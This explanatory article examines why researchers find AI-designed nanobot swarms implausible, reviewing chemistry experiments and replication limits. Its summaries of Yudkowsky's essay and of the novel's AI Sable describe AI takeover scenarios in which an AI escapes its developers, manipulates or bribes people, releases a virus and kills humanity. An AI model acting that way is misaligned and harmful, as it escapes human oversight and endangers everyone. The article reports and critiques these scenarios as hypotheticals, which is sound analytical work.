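# Why researchers judge the nanobot swarms of AI doom fiction implausible

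## What the stories show and what an attack would require

A nanobot is a hypothetical machine, from a few nanometres to a few micrometres across, that senses its surroundings, moves and acts by itself. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre.) Nobody has built one, though laboratories have built larger machines called microrobots, usually tens to hundreds of micrometres across. Nanobots have long appeared in novels, films and warnings about technology, mostly as a swarm that multiplies out of control and kills people or strips the planet of life. In some recent versions, the swarm is designed by a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. Critics in physics, chemistry and AI research find such an attack implausible, though not all for the same reason. A smaller group of writers replies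 that the machines are possible and the danger is real.

### Four versions of the swarm

The engineer Eric Drexler gave the idea its best-known early form in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a nonfiction book about molecular nanotechnology, his proposal to manufacture things by placing molecules mechanically with atomic precision. A machine with that ability might be a replicator, able to build working copies of itself from the material around it. Drexler imagined artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, crowding out real plants with foliage that nothing could eat. He also imagined tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that could "spread like blowing pollen" and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This outcome is popularly called grey goo. Robert Freitas, who works on theoretical designs for medical nanobots, quotes Drexler's passage in *Some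 Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) and prefers the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the whole living environment.

Drexler meant the passage as a warning about a real technology, and he came to dislike what popular culture made of it. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, complained that films and games had turned his machines into bug-like things that would inevitably run amok. He wrote that a sensibly designed replicator would need specially prepared materials and so would be harmless outdoors. Further study had also convinced him that manufacturing did not need tiny replicators, because a desktop-sized factory full of molecular machinery would be simpler and more efficient. The 2006 letter retracts less of the 1986 passage than it might seem to, because it concerns what a sensible engineer would choose to make, not what tough replicators could do if somebody made them.

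Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002) is a cautionary novel. According to Publishers Weekly's review, a company called Xymos, short of money and taking risks, makes nanoparticles that are supposed to work together as a military camera, coordinated by software that imitates predators and prey. A swarm escapes into the desert, where it feeds on mammals, including people, reproduces, and learns mimicry. The reviewer for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, focused on the lack of a safeguard like the governor that stopped steam engines from running away. Crichton's engineers remove the self-limiting parts to make their robots more efficient. The danger comes from evolution, as simple agents without central control develop behaviour that nobody planned, and the book contains no superintelligence. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing the novel, objected that creatures so small could not fly fast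 enough to chase anyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for two decades, offers his version as an illustration of a real risk. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to firms that turn them into proteins. It bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a primitive nanofactory, a system of molecular machines that can build other machines. These then build "diamondoid bacteria". Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but in this debate it means any stiff, densely bonded material like diamond. The "bacteria" run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They might join into miniature rockets or jets to ride the jet stream around the world. Then they enter people's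 bloodstreams, hide, and strike on a timer.

Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently powerful AI could do at least this much and would probably find something better. A critic who shows that the beaker route fails has refuted his example, but Yudkowsky can still say that the AI would take another route. The example still has some importance to his argument, since he says he chose nanotechnology because there is already detailed analysis of what looks physically attainable.

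The longest of the four is the story of Sable, an AI in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable escapes from the company that trained it and arranges the release of an engineered virus that gives each infected person twelve kinds of cancer. A tenth of humanity is dead within six months, and robots and copies of Sable take over their work. Three years after its escape, Sable works out how to improve itself and becomes a superintelligence. Within about a week of experiments, it develops improved versions of the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in living cells. These lead to replicators that have diamond-like strength, are built from elements in the air, and double in number perhaps every hour. Sable then either kills people outright or causes their deaths by boiling the oceans to cool its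 fusion reactors or covering the cropland with solar collectors.

*Resources for Part II*, a page on the book's website, says the scenario "isn't a prediction", and *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. Another page of the site calls the ending, in which the replicators appear, an "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a longer online supplement, says the takeover does not assume a general ability to manufacture with atomic precision. These statements are compatible if one separates the takeover from its aftermath. Sable wins by hacking, manipulation and a virus, and the replicators arrive when human resistance hardly matters any more. *More Was Possible*, a critical review by Collier (2025), nonetheless picked out the diamond-strength machines as a "Yudkowsky classic",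 understandably, since the same imagined device does the killing in the 2022 essay.

### The steps of an attack

The four versions differ in who builds the swarm and why, but every one of them needs the same things to happen.

1. Somebody or something makes a first working machine. Crichton has a factory in the desert for this, and Yudkowsky a beaker.
2. The machine copies itself, and the copies do the same. A solid diamond sphere one micrometre across weighs about two trillionths of a gram, so a single tonne of them would contain more than 500 quadrillion.
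3. Every copy finds energy, whether from sunlight, from chemical fuel or from the flesh of its victims.
4. The swarm travels. Drifting like pollen is enough for some purposes, while Crichton's swarm has to pursue people who run away.
5. The machines keep working in sunlight, rain, dirt and oxygen and, in Yudkowsky's version, inside a human body with an immune system.
6. They do harm on a very large scale, faster than people can respond.

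The last item does not follow automatically from the others. In their supplement on nanotechnology, Yudkowsky and Soares describe replicators that drift through the open air until almost everyone has inhaled at least one, then all release botulinum toxin at the same moment. They put the lethal dose at a millionth of a gram, which is about half a million times the weight of the diamond sphere in the list above. One inhaled machine of that size could not carry the dose. It would have to make the toxin inside the body from materials there, or multiply there first, and either would be a further feat of engineering.

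The attack fails if any step is missing. A replicator that runs out of energy after the tenth copy could not carry it out, and neither could one that works only in a sealed vessel. This is the main reason to doubt long scenarios more than short ones. If each of six steps had an independent one-in-two chance of working, the chance of all six working would be 1 in 64.

But the steps aren't independent. A designer who had solved the first would know a lot that is relevant to the rest, so multiplying guesses for each step can't give the true odds. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineering needs only one path that works, even if a thousand others fail. That reply is a good one for any single step, since there may be many ways to supply energy or to travel, but a designer would still have to solve every step.

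### Sizes, surfaces and heat

Much of the disagreement depends on how different the world is at the size of a nanobot. The right-hand column below shows everything enlarged by the factor that would make a nanobot one micrometre across as long as a car.

| Object | Approximate size | Enlarged four million times |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon atom | 0.15 nanometres | a grain of sand, 0.6 mm |
| Haemoglobin, a protein | 6 nanometres | 2.4 cm |
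| Influenza virus | 100 nanometres | 40 cm |
| Nanobot of the size used here | 1 micrometre | 4 m |
| Gut bacterium (*E. coli*) | 2 micrometres long | 8 m |
| Human hair | 50–100 micrometres thick | 200–400 m |
| Smallest autonomous microrobots | a few hundred micrometres long | about 1 km |

According to Publishers Weekly's review of the audiobook of *Prey*, the goal around the time of the novel was to build machines about a thousand times smaller than the diameter of a hair. That is the size of a virus, as the table shows. A microrobot 200 micrometres across has eight million times the volume of a nanobot one micrometre across, so its builders have that much more room for a power supply, a sensor and a computer.

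Even a machine as small as a nanobot would contain a very large number of atoms. A cube of diamond one micrometre on each side has roughly 180 billion. By comparison, a planetary gear design inspired by Drexler's work has about 3,500 atoms, and the motor that turns a bacterium's tail has over a million, according to the same supplement. Nobody has built the gear, and a whole machine would be much harder to design, let alone assemble.

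Two facts of physics govern what happens at this scale. The first is that surface area grows relative to volume as things shrink. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface area of π*d*² and a volume of π*d*³/6, a ratio of 6/*d*. Reducing the diameter from a centimetre to a micrometre, a factor of ten thousand, therefore gives each unit of volume ten thousand times as much surface. Similarly, cutting a one-centimetre cube into one-micrometre cubes increases the total surface area from six square centimetres to six square metres, while the amount of material stays the same.

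The smaller a machine is, therefore, the more surface effects such as drag and stickiness matter compared with effects that depend on bulk, such as weight. This is why a pebble drops and dust hangs in the air. A nanobot can take in food or light quickly for its size, and it sheds heat easily. But it stores very little fuel, it clings to whatever it touches, and oxygen or water can attack a large share of its substance at once.

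The other fact is that heat keeps molecules in constant motion. At temperature *T* the typical energy of this motion is *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 0.004 attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes around half an attojoule, over a hundred times as much, so ordinary warmth almost never does it. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than such bonds, and perhaps far weaker, so heat loosens them all the time. Diamond appeals to designers of nanobots because it is held together by carbon-carbon bonds.

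Heat would jostle even a nanobot made of stiff material. Water molecules strike a floating nanobot unevenly from all sides and push it about. A sphere one micrometre across drifts by roughly its own diameter in a second. Heat also shakes moving parts. If a spring-like support of stiffness *s* holds a tool in place, the tip wobbles by a typical distance of √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*s*). With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the wobble is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. With a hundredth of that stiffness, it is 0.2 nanometres, which is too much to hold the tip over one atom rather than its neighbour.

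None of this rules out molecular machinery, because living cells are full of it. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second while surrounding molecules jostle it. Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case on examples like this.

### What "implausible" can mean

People who call nanobot swarms implausible may be making any of three claims, and arguments about the subject often slide from one to another.

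The strongest claim against the fictional nanobot is that it is physically impossible because it would break a law of nature, for instance by using more energy than its surroundings supply. A calculation can settle this, but only if the machine's abilities are specified. "Nanobots are impossible" is too vague to test, but somebody could check the claim that a one-micrometre machine cannot fly against a strong wind. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley said that self-replicating nanobots were impossible, according to Drexler, who was his opponent in the dispute.

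A more modest claim is that nobody yet knows how to build the machine, which a discovery could change. Drexler reports that a committee of the US National Research Council examined his designs in 2006 and concluded that properties such as their speed and error rates "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". That conclusion doesn't rule the designs out, but it doesn't show how to build them either. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the Sable book, similarly doesn't say that physics forbids microscopic self-replicating factories, but argues that inventing them might be "far from a piece of cake", especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

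Yudkowsky and Soares accept the distinction. One of their examples is an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998, a diamond or corundum pressure vessel one micrometre across. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a natural cell. They write that actually building it is "another matter entirely", but guess that a superintelligence could close the gap between design and construction mostly by thinking, with fairly little experiment. Critics such as Kraus disagree with that guess, and calculations about diamond can't settle the disagreement.

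The remaining claim is that nanobots, even if someone could build them, would be a poor weapon compared with alternatives such as an engineered pathogen or small armed drones like those in the film *Slaughterbots*. A critic can hold this view and still accept all of Drexler's calculations. The Sable story lends it some support, because for most of the plot the AI has no nanobots and kills people with a virus.

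## Building the first machine atom by atom

Every version of the swarm starts with one working machine, and ordinary chemistry offers no obvious way to make it. Chemists mix reactive substances in a liquid or a gas, where the molecules collide at random until enough of them have joined in the desired way. This works very well for producing vast numbers of identical small molecules, but it doesn't let the chemist choose where each atom goes, which is roughly what building a gearbox or a computer out of diamond would require. Living cells do build motors, but from folded proteins, which are much softer than the "diamondoid" machines of Yudkowsky's essay.

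Drexler proposes building the first machine by mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen positions. Researchers have produced a lot of theory about it but few experiments, though results from 2026 have made parts of the older debate outdated.

### The procedure on paper

The most detailed plan for doing this with diamond came from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers that Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started in 2000. The cycle below follows the group's *What is a Nanofactory?*, with a pair of carbon atoms as the example.

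1. A tool picks up the carbon pair. The tool is itself a molecule, and it holds the pair by a chemical bond.
2. A positioning device moves the tool until the pair faces the chosen spot on the workpiece.
3. The device presses the two together, and the pair bonds to the workpiece while still attached to the tool.
4. The device pulls the tool away. If the designer has chosen the tool well, its bond to the pair breaks and the pair stays behind.
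5. The tool collects another pair, and the cycle starts again.

The Collaboration usually assumes an ultra-high vacuum, since a stray molecule could react with the carbon before it reached its place. Step 4 has no counterpart in ordinary building work. A bricklayer holds a brick by friction, which doesn't exist for a single atom, so the tool has to bond to its cargo. As titotal (2023) put it in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, this is like gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away. (The name is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale.)

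Drexler worked out the theory in *Nanosystems* (1992), a textbook based on his MIT doctoral thesis. He argues that machines could position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, that each device could perform more than a million operations a second, and that a system of such devices could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. He uses standard physics to calculate stiffness, friction, thermal vibration and error rates for whole classes of mechanism, and he designs some small parts, such as bearings, down to the individual atom.

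The larger machines in the book are less detailed. For example, Drexler gives the dimensions of a robot arm about 100 nanometres tall, containing some four million atoms, and a stiffness of around 25 newtons per metre, but he doesn't say where every atom goes. At that stiffness, heat would make the tip wobble by about 0.013 nanometres at room temperature, less than a tenth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond, so heat alone would not make the arm unworkable. But the book contains no complete blueprint for a nanofactory, and its chapters on how to develop one from existing laboratory technology discuss possible routes in general terms. titotal called the thesis "an impressive first theoretical pass", given the computers of the time, and added that most scientists were extremely sceptical of Drexler's designs for an assembler.

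Building diamond also requires more than one kind of tool. Hydrogen atoms normally cap its surface, and a tool has to remove them wherever carbon will be added. In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), Freitas and Merkle proposed nine tools, including one to remove hydrogen, one to put it back and one to place pairs of carbon atoms. They analysed 65 reaction sequences, including the steps for reloading the tools, using only computer calculations.

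### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known criticism of this scheme came from Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In his September 2001 Scientific American article "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", he pictured an assembler as a tiny robot that picks up atoms with its fingers.

Smalley objected that the machine's fingers would be too fat. In a typical reaction, he wrote, between five and fifteen atoms near the site move together in a space no more than a nanometre on each side. To fully control the reaction, a machine would need to hold every one of them, but its fingers would also be made of atoms and could not all fit. He also objected that the fingers would be too sticky, because the atoms at their tips would bond to whatever they carried and often would not release it. He considered both problems fundamental, so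 he was claiming that such a machine was physically impossible.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and Chemical & Engineering News published a longer exchange between the two men that December. He said that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a tool brings one reactive group to the right spot, and the surrounding atoms then move under the ordinary forces between them, as in any reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes also steer reactions without gripping every atom. Smalley accepted the point about enzymes but objected that enzyme chemistry would require water and limit the range of materials. Drexler said that his machines would work without enzymes or water. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended.

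Drexler was right that Smalley had attacked a machine that doesn't appear in *Nanosystems*. This answers Smalley's original "fat fingers" objection, but it doesn't show that any particular tool would work. Smalley expected failure and Drexler expected success, both for general reasons. Smalley hadn't calculated what would happen with a specific tool on a specific surface, and Drexler had no experiment in which a machine built anything.

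The sticky-fingers objection also applies to a tool that has no fingers and holds its cargo by a chemical bond. The tool still has to release the cargo in step 4, and whether it does depends on which bond breaks first. That differs from one tool to another, so the objection is a poor argument against the whole idea, but every tool designer has to deal with it. titotal describes a British team's molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule on one side, swings across and releases it on the other. But changes in acidity drive the arm, and it handles soft organic molecules in a solution, so it provides little evidence about diamond.

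### Two carbon atoms on diamond

Merkle and Freitas had already begun to study the release problem for one job, placing a pair of carbon atoms (a dimer) on diamond. Their *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2003) analysed tools made from small diamond-like cages. The design replaces the two carbon atoms that hold the dimer with heavier, chemically similar atoms, such as silicon or germanium, which they hoped would make the dimer easier to detach. They calculated that such a tool should be stable in a vacuum and able to hold the dimer.

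In a 2004 follow-up, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part II*, David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle simulated the placement itself. They used density functional theory, which approximates the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics. The energies titotal reports are in electronvolts. One electronvolt is 0.16 attojoules, or about forty times the typical energy of heat motion at room temperature.

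When the loaded tool touches the diamond, the total energy falls by about 3 electronvolts, so the pair should bond to the surface readily. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the pair behind takes about 5 electronvolts, which the positioning device can supply by pulling with an average force of about three billionths of a newton over a quarter of a nanometre. But the tool may pull the pair off the surface again. This takes less energy, only the 3 electronvolts released on contact, because the atoms return to where they started.

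Mann and his colleagues then simulated the motion of the atoms during withdrawal. Placement failed four times out of five with the germanium tool and every time with the silicon tool. They judged this good enough for a proof of concept but not for manufacturing, which seems fair, since at one success in five the chance of ten correct placements in a row is about one in ten million. They attributed the germanium tool's successes to 17 electronvolts of internal energy in the simulated atoms, which could sometimes carry the pair over the extra barrier. titotal said that a reviewer should have asked where that figure came from.

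The study also found that two tools that met end to end would tend to fuse, and that a tool that touched another's hydrogen atoms would tear some of them off and become useless. A designer could avoid this by keeping the tools apart, but a factory needs a great many of them close together.

Two years later, a more elaborate simulation gave much better results. In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), Peng, Freitas, Merkle and three colleagues simulated the atoms' movements step by step for tools containing silicon, germanium or tin. According to the Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, the simulation took over 100,000 hours of processor time, and the germanium tool placed the pair at both room temperature and 80 kelvin, close to the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

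titotal found it odd that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, while admitting to knowing too little about how such simulations treat mechanical force. The result isn't absurd. At a given temperature, atoms don't simply settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy, because the number of ways they can vibrate matters too, and the path along which the tool pulls can decide which bond gives way. Still, two studies with overlapping authors got very different success rates for the same type of tool, and this suggests that the answer depended heavily on the method of simulation. Both also assumed a clean surface and a tool that was already in the right place. Freitas's patent, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, includes calculations of what happens when the pair lands slightly off target, which can leave a stable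 defect in the growing surface.

### Ten months on diamond

Only an experiment could settle the matter, and just one experimental team joined the Collaboration, that of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had started as a critic. In 2004 the physicist Richard Jones published Moriarty's critique of Freitas's scheme on his blog, Soft Machines, followed by 56 pages of correspondence between Moriarty and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Moriarty called even the basic carbon-placing reaction "practically near-impossible". He asked, for instance, how one tool a few atoms wide would find another. He had also met the "sticky fingers" problem in his own work, and wrote that he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck irreversibly to the tip of his microscope.

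He still thought the research was worth doing. The Nottingham experiments started in October 2008 with about $3 million for five years. Moriarty later told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images from an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a fine tip. Without a sharp image, an experimenter can't tell whether the carbon pair has landed, so the group never tested the simulations.

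The reasons were mostly practical. A microscope tip often loses its atomic sharpness. On silicon, the operator can restore it with a voltage pulse or by pushing it gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this, so the operator has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also hard to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200°C and cooling. As far as titotal could find in 2023, only one group had ever imaged a diamond surface atom by atom with this kind of microscope. Moriarty's team switched to silicon after about a year and did much better there, achieving a mechanical switch that a tip could operate, but nobody in the project placed carbon on any surface.

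By titotal's account, the Nanofactory Collaboration planned four stages: make mechanosynthesis work on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures under computer control, run many assembly lines in parallel, and build a nanofactory. The first three were due by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. The 25 entries on the Collaboration's list of its own output, last updated in December 2013, are computer studies, designs, books, lectures and patents. None is an experiment in which anyone placed an atom.

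How much this counts against the idea depends partly on funding. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' donated time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and about $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, and was asking for $1 million to $5 million. A group with so few resources could easily fail at something possible. But more money would not have quickly made diamond easier to image, and none of the simulations had shown that imaging would stop the theorists. An AI that designed nanobots by calculation alone could miss similar problems.

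### Carbon on silicon

In 2023 titotal called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead", but allowed that a new technique might revive it. Freitas and Merkle had not given up, and both co-wrote a series of papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing in three dimensions. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) presented the company's method, and two preprints in 2026 applied it to carbon.

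An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip over a flat sample and measures the tiny electric current between them, which changes steeply with distance. CBN reverses this arrangement by moving a flat-ended silicon chip, which serves as the building site, above a sample with scattered molecules that stick up like posts. Each molecule acts as both the microscope's tip and a tool. After using one, the operator moves to a fresh one nearby, so the company avoids much of the tip repair that delayed the Nottingham group.

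The molecule descends from the earlier designs. It has three legs that attach to silicon, a cage of adamantane (the simplest diamondoid in the chemists' sense), a germanium atom on top of the cage and a pair of carbon atoms on the germanium. An iodine atom caps the pair until the operator needs the carbon atoms.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues worked at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. They started with silicon whose surface atoms all carried hydrogen, and used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, leaving two reactive spots. They stripped the iodine from a tool at a safe distance, lined the tool up with the spots and switched off the voltage. Then they brought the surfaces together and apart again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time and taking an image after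 every attempt, until the image changed. In their simulation, the carbon bonds to one silicon atom, the germanium bond breaks as the tool withdraws, and the carbon pair tips over to bond with the second silicon atom.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team also laid down nine pairs in an X, and placed a second pair on top of an existing one to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four placements, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, about 70 per cent of attempts at the eight-atom pattern would finish without a mistake. The last placement had the lowest success rate, and its site was the most crowded. One explanation that Cowie and colleagues consider for a recurring failure at this step is that the incoming carbon bonds to the neighbouring chain. That would be a mild version of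 Smalley's worry about cramped reaction sites.

In the companion preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) measured how often the sticky fingers problem occurs. They pressed the same tool against bare silicon, with no hydrogen or prepared spots, and the carbon stayed behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54 per cent. In many of the others, the tool kept its carbon and also tore a silicon atom out of the surface. They then made a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, and never left any carbon behind. A tool with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent could still succeed 163 times in a row. They used the new tool to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten silicon atoms, and in another case to remove a stray atom that an earlier step had left on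 the surface.

Smalley was right that getting a tool to let go is a serious problem, but wrong to think it could not be solved. Whether a tool lets go depends on as little as one atom in the tool and the hydrogen on the surface, and a chemist can adjust both. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the tool's bond to the carbon was very slightly stronger than the carbon's bond to the silicon, 5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts. From those figures alone, one would expect the tool to keep its carbon at least half the time, but on the prepared surface it nearly always let go. In the old dispute over simulations, this result makes the optimistic one from 2006 somewhat easier to believe, although nobody has tested it on diamond.

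All this evidence comes from one company with a commercial stake in the result. Blue and colleagues disclose that CBN has filed patents and regards the underlying data as its intellectual property, though academics may ask for some of it. Both 2026 papers are preprints. The teams infer what they have built by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, and the images can't show what type of bond joins two carbon atoms. The agreement across hundreds of attempts is good evidence that carbon ended up where they say, but replication by an outside laboratory would be better.

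### From a pattern to a machine

Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled "even a rudimentary 3D structure" with scanning probes. He said that researchers mostly pushed, pulled or slid atoms across a surface, and that routinely picking an atom up and putting it down again was much harder. CBN has since made a good start on routinely picking atoms up and putting them down.

The claim about three-dimensional structures still appears to hold. *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, a 2026 Hackaday article, credited the company with building 3D carbon structures, but Cowie and colleagues more cautiously present "three-dimensional carbon architectures" as something their work could lead to. The closest they came is the four-atom chain, which they extended by adding carbon from above. It might generously be called a rudimentary 3D structure, but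 it is attached to the silicon at both ends, has no second layer or moving parts, and can't leave the surface. The L-shaped pit has depth, but it is a hole in an existing crystal.

Set against the Collaboration's four stages, the position in October 2026 looks like this:

| Stage | Planned for | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanosynthesis on diamond | 2023 | None on diamond. Carbon pairs on silicon, with 93% success at 4 kelvin |
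| Complex structures under computer control | 2023 | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms and chains of four |
| Many assembly lines in parallel | 2023 | None from CBN, which places one pair at a time |
| A nanofactory able to build another | 2030 | Designs and simulations |

The error rate shows most clearly how far researchers are from building a nanobot. A one-micrometre cube of diamond would take about 90 billion carbon pairs. To have an even chance of placing them all without a mistake, a builder would need an error rate of around one in 130 billion. CBN's rate for a single pair is about one in fifteen. A real machine could tolerate some defects, and its builder could correct others as Blue and colleagues did, so a higher error rate would be acceptable. But correction takes time and works only if the builder notices the mistake before later atoms cover it.

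Once the atoms were in place, the parts they formed would also have to be assembled. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects a medical nanobot of about this size to have millions of basic parts, in tens of thousands of components. The builder would have to free each part from the surface it grew on, carry it elsewhere and fit it to the others without it sticking in the wrong place, which is well beyond what CBN's experiments have done.

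Automation will help with this slow work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. Moriarty has suggested in a book that machine learning could sharpen tips, classify images and position atoms, tasks that take up much of an experimenter's day. Automation doesn't change which bond breaks when the tool pulls away, but it would let a laboratory try many more tools. Given the research effort in 2023, titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least sixty years off, if it ever came. CBN's results are a reason to shorten that guess, though hardly to a few years.

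Yudkowsky's beaker method doesn't use a microscope. Its first stage, in which proteins assemble themselves, is more credible because it borrows from biology. The second stage, building in diamond-like materials, runs into the chemical problem described above, because a bare carbon pair is extremely reactive. Even in CBN's vacuum, it pulled a hydrogen atom from the neighbouring surface in nine of 351 attempts, and a beaker of water is full of hydrogen. A protein machine would need a dry, sealed space to work in, or a gentler chemistry that nobody has yet demonstrated for diamond. titotal also asked why a tool would work better when held by a wobbly biological robot than under a computer-controlled microscope, and how the robot would stop two tools from sticking together. Drexler's route is sensible, but it passes through several generations of intermediate machines, each stiffer than the last,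 which a designer would have to invent before the first nanobot.

Speed is the other obstacle. At one carbon pair a minute, a single microscope would take about 170,000 years to place the atoms of one nanobot. At the speed projected in *Nanosystems*, a million operations a second, a device would need about 25 hours, which is still too slow to build a swarm one machine at a time. Smalley calculated in 2001 that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make an ounce of material, so the first machine would have to be able to copy itself.

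## Copying itself: speed, raw materials and the comparison with living cells

In theory, a machine that copies itself could quickly produce enough machines for a swarm. One becomes two, two become four, and after ten rounds there are about a thousand. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Freitas calculated how soon such machines could turn the living world into copies of themselves.

He began with the smallest replicator he thought plausible. It has two of Drexler's robot arms, with four million atoms each, plus a simple computer and whatever else it needs to work alone, about 70 million atoms in all. That gives it a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, close to that of the smallest cells that can live independently. An arm that carried out a million operations a second would need a minute or so to place 70 million atoms, and Freitas settled on 100 seconds per copy. (The solid diamond nanobot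 that would take 25 hours has some 2,500 times as many atoms.)

He estimated that the carbon in all living things would supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. The number of doublings needed to get there from a single replicator is

*n* = log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 109.

At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take about three hours. Freitas's own total was about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours, because he assumed every new part would start work at once, before the rest of its machine was built. He thought it would usually be simpler in practice to finish each copy first. He also left out waste heat at this stage, though it would slow the process enormously.

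Starting with a tonne of replicators, or nearly 600 quintillion of them, only cuts the time from three hours to a little over one. A longer copying time lengthens the whole process in proportion, but machines that each needed a full day to copy themselves would still finish in 109 days. Critics therefore gain little by arguing that 100 seconds is too optimistic. The assumption that copying never slows down is weaker, because half of the final mass appears in the last 100 seconds, when the machines would have to find and digest as much food as in all the previous rounds combined.

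### Why bacteria have not eaten the Earth

The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes, 109 doublings take about 36 hours. A gut bacterium weighs several hundred times as much as Freitas's replicator, so it would need only about 100 doublings, or 33 hours, to reach the same total mass. Yet bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without converting most of the planet into bacteria.

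Freitas cites an estimate of 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria alive today. One cell dividing at full speed could produce that many in 34 hours. Since the total isn't growing rapidly, bacteria must die almost as often as they divide.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists what a population needs to keep growing exponentially. It needs plenty of materials, energy and information, room to build and move, and a way to get rid of waste without interfering with copying. Its members also mustn't die or be killed by predators too fast. Bacteria in fresh, warm broth have all of this for a few hours, but outdoors they rarely have it for long.

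Crowding alone can greatly slow replication. Square machines that sit on flat ground, cannot move and build copies along their four sides would number 16 after four rounds, as doubling predicts. By then, however, the ones in the middle have neighbours on every side, and only those at the edge can build. For one such layout, Freitas and Merkle quote a formula of 2*n*² − 6*n* + 8 machines after *n* rounds. This gives about 23,000 machines after 109 rounds, whereas unlimited doubling would give 6 × 10³². Scattering the first machines over many sites delays the slowdown until the patches meet.

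Limited food has a similar effect. Ecologists often describe it with the logistic equation,

d*N*/d*t* = *RN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the number of replicators, *R* is their growth rate when nothing holds them back and *K* is the largest number the environment can support. While *N* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As *N* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. For a bacterium, *K* depends on what it can digest nearby. The fastest ones, as Freitas points out, can use only certain kinds of food and need the right temperature and acidity. In much of the open ocean, algae stop growing for want of iron, however much sunlight they have. Grey goo needs a replicator that can eat nearly everything, so that *K* is the whole biosphere, and no fast-growing bacterium is like that.

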